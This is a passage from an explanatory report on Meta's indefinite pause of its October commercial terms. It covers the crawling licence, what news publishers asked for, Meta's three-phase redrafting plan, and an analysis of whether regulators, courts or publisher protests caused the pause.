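- the Product Catalog Terms, for businesses that list goods on Meta's platforms
- the Self-Serve Ad Terms, for advertisements bought through Meta's online tools
- the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms, for AI tools that make advertisements

All four sets of terms remain separate for now, although Meta had planned to merge them into two. This matters to some advertisers because the Ad Creative terms keep their narrow limit on how Meta may use what it crawls.

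In the notice that Tameez quoted, Meta wrote that "our existing terms remain in effect". Under those terms, a newspaper that has a Page but does not advertise gives Meta a licence to its posts but no contractual permission to crawl its website. Advertisers are less protected because the advertising terms still in force allow crawling and, according to Southern, training.

The pause also did not stop any of Meta's crawlers, even on sites that never agreed to crawling. Publishers have the same ways to keep them out as before.

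Keeping a Page during the pause does not mean a publisher accepts the October terms, but Meta can again treat continued use as acceptance. According to ConductAtlas, businesses that disagreed with an update already had to stop using Meta's products commercially under the Commercial Terms in force before October. It found similar clauses on 284 platforms. The pause did not remove this standard choice between accepting and leaving from Meta's contract.

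Meta has not given up the right to propose similar terms. Manic (2026), in *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms*, advises businesses to plan as if the terms will never get better, and warns that the pushback worked once but may not work again. This is sensible advice for a business deciding how much to depend on Facebook, but as a forecast it is probably too pessimistic for news publishers, who now have an open CMA case, two injunctions and trade bodies that will be looking for the next draft. A business such as a bakery has no such defences of its own, and would benefit only if publishers or regulators won changes that applied to everyone.

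### Meta's plan for a new draft

Meta set out its next steps on 18 November in a post called *Our approach to updating our commercial terms of service*. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 described the plan in detail two days later.

Meta wants to use the first phase to identify the main concerns about the October draft, and has begun meeting news organisations and international trade bodies. It has explained to them how its crawlers work and what products it hopes to build under future terms. It expects the talks to continue for several months.

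In the second phase, Meta will revise the wording based on the feedback it has received. In the third phase, due to begin in early 2027, Meta will discuss the revised draft with publishers, other interested groups and regulators before bringing it into force. Meta also plans to publish a document explaining the terms.

Account holders will then get the usual advance notice and time to review the final version, though Meta has not specified how long they will have. In October it allowed four weeks between the first notice in its business dashboard and the planned start. That would be a short time for a small publisher without a lawyer to assess a new licence and, if necessary, prepare to leave. As of 20 November there was no new start date.

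The plan is more specific than anything Meta offered in October, and it gives publishers a chance to object before the text is final. But Meta did not identify the clauses it would change or promise to drop the crawling permission. It also kept the final decision, so publishers could spend months in meetings and still receive terms they cannot accept.

The explanatory document could help if it answers questions Meta has so far avoided, such as whether it would use test accounts to get past paywalls. Its legal value would depend on whether the contract refers to it. If the terms allowed Meta to use "any content" and the document described only product prices, Meta could still try to rely on the broader wording. Matt Topic, the media lawyer who reviewed the first draft, made a similar point about the October delay, saying publishers "don't need more PR statements or explanations", Abu-Fadel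 reports.

Meta will be redrafting the terms while the CMA investigates. The CMA plans to gather information until January, shortly before Meta expects to show regulators its new text. If the CMA thought the revised terms solved the problem, it could ask Meta to make the important parts formal commitments. That would give publishers some protection if Meta later changed its mind.

### What publishers asked for

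Theo Bamber of the News Media Association called the October delay "a pause not a solution" and wanted regulators to obtain clearer public commitments from Meta before 20 November. On 4 November he said again that delay was "not a solution". Both remarks predate the indefinite pause, but his objection still applies because Meta has removed the deadline without settling what it may do with publishers' work.

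Two sets of demands give a better idea of what a solution would contain. The Norwegian publishers wanted Meta to promise to respect their reservations against scraping, make separate paid agreements for any use of journalism in AI, and not marginalise publishers that refused the new terms.

The News/Media Alliance asked Meta to withdraw the October draft and proposed four topics for talks about any future draft: the products and uses Meta had in mind, a way to opt in to scraping separately from opening a business account, exactly which bots Meta would use, and how it would respect robots.txt files, registration walls and paywalls.

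Both lists cover robots.txt and separating consent to scraping from use of the platform. The Norwegian list is more demanding because it consists of promises and includes payment. The Alliance complained in its letter that publishers would get no compensation, but payment is not among the four topics on its list. The Alliance also did not ask for protection against retaliation, which would matter to a publisher whose posts reached fewer people after it refused a licence.

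| Demand | Who made it | What Meta has publicly said or done | Met so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect robots.txt and similar reservations | Both | States that it follows robots.txt, with exceptions for two crawlers | Partly |
| Respect registration walls and paywalls | News/Media Alliance | Declined to say whether test accounts would get past paywalls | No |
| Identify the bots | News/Media Alliance | Lists its five "most common" crawlers | Partly |
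| Specify products and uses | News/Media Alliance | Says the crawling terms cover ads and business products; has briefed publishers on planned products | Partly |
| Separate scraping from having an account | Both | No offer | No |
| Pay for AI use | Norwegian publishers | Has deals with some publishers, but has made no general offer | For a few publishers |
| Do not penalise refusal | Norwegian publishers | No promise | No |

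Meta comes closest on robots.txt. In its November post, it stressed that it follows the standard as described on its developer site. That site still exempts the fetcher that acts for users, and the contract still doesn't include the assurance.

The demand to identify bots is easier to meet than most of the others, because Meta already publishes most of the information needed. It would need to complete its list of crawlers and promise to use no others for scraping under the terms. Governments have begun asking for similar disclosure. In a code of principles, Japan's Cabinet Office asks generative AI companies to publish the names and purposes of their crawlers and to disclose whether they respect paywalls and robots.txt, according to 日本時事新聞.

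Meta has not offered the separate opt-in, which would do the most to address the publishers' complaint. With an opt-in, the Harwick Courier, the invented newspaper from earlier sections, could keep its Page, refuse the crawling licence and negotiate a price if Meta wanted its articles. Meta could still check advertisements under a permission covering only the pages a business advertises.

### Why Meta paused

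Stone's post began by acknowledging publishers' feedback, and in November Meta wrote that it had paused the terms after hearing concerns from news organisations and others about how the draft would apply to its crawlers. Meta has not publicly attributed the pause to any regulator or court.

This explanation is plausible, but it also suits Meta, because a company looks better listening to its partners than giving way to an investigator. The CMA also benefits from its own account, which links the first delay to its discussions with Meta and so makes the regulator look effective.

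Meta reworded the draft on 16 October, a day after Nieman Lab's report and three days before the CMA wrote to the company. Criticism from journalists and legal experts is therefore the most likely reason for the rewording. Meta kept the 30 October start date at that point.

A week later, after the pressure had grown, Meta moved the date. By then the CMA had written to Meta and arranged a meeting, and the European Commission had discussed the terms with it. The News/Media Alliance had sent its letter to Zuckerberg the day before. WAN-IFRA, the global association of news publishers, had written to Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs. The regulators probably influenced the delay, since both Reuters and the CMA connect them with it, but the publishers' letters arrived so close to it that no one outside Meta can rule out their influence.

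No court had ruled on the terms when Meta postponed them. Tomter and Aasen reported the Norwegian court application on 27 October, four days after the postponement. MBL's *Norske mediehus går til retten for å stoppe Meta* (2026) described Norway as the first country to ask a court to stop the terms. Meta could still have acted in anticipation of lawsuits. The competition lawyer Thomas Höppner suggested that the delay might have been a way to make injunctions harder to get.

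The pledge to consult and the Oslo ruling both came on 28 October. The identification number of Stone's post on X, which encodes the time of posting, corresponds to 4.47 pm in Oslo. MBL's *Norske mediehus har vunnet frem i retten mot Meta* (2026) includes a screenshot with the time 5.20 pm in its file name. This suggests that MBL announced its victory after Stone posted, but the court could have told the parties earlier in the day. Either way, the application had been public since the previous morning, so Meta had reason to expect a ruling soon.

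By 5 November the CMA had opened its case and the Brazilian court had issued its order. These actions may have persuaded Meta to pause the terms everywhere instead of preparing different versions for different countries. But Stone had already written that the consultation might run past 20 November, so the final pause may only have confirmed a decision Meta had made a week earlier.

Without the publishers' protests, there would probably have been little official action. The CMA acted partly on complaints from the News Media Association, and publishers brought both court cases. The sequence suggests that protest alone was enough to make Meta change the wording, but that Meta moved the date only once regulators were involved. This conclusion is tentative because the protests were also growing throughout the same week.

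Outsiders do not know what the CMA told Meta in private, including whether it threatened a temporary order. They also do not know whether Meta already expected the CMA to open a case when Stone made the pledge two days earlier. Advertisers might have had some influence too. Guaglione reported that Meta wanted the first delay partly to explain the changes to its advertising partners. Any objections from them could have carried more weight than a newspaper's because advertisers pay Meta directly.
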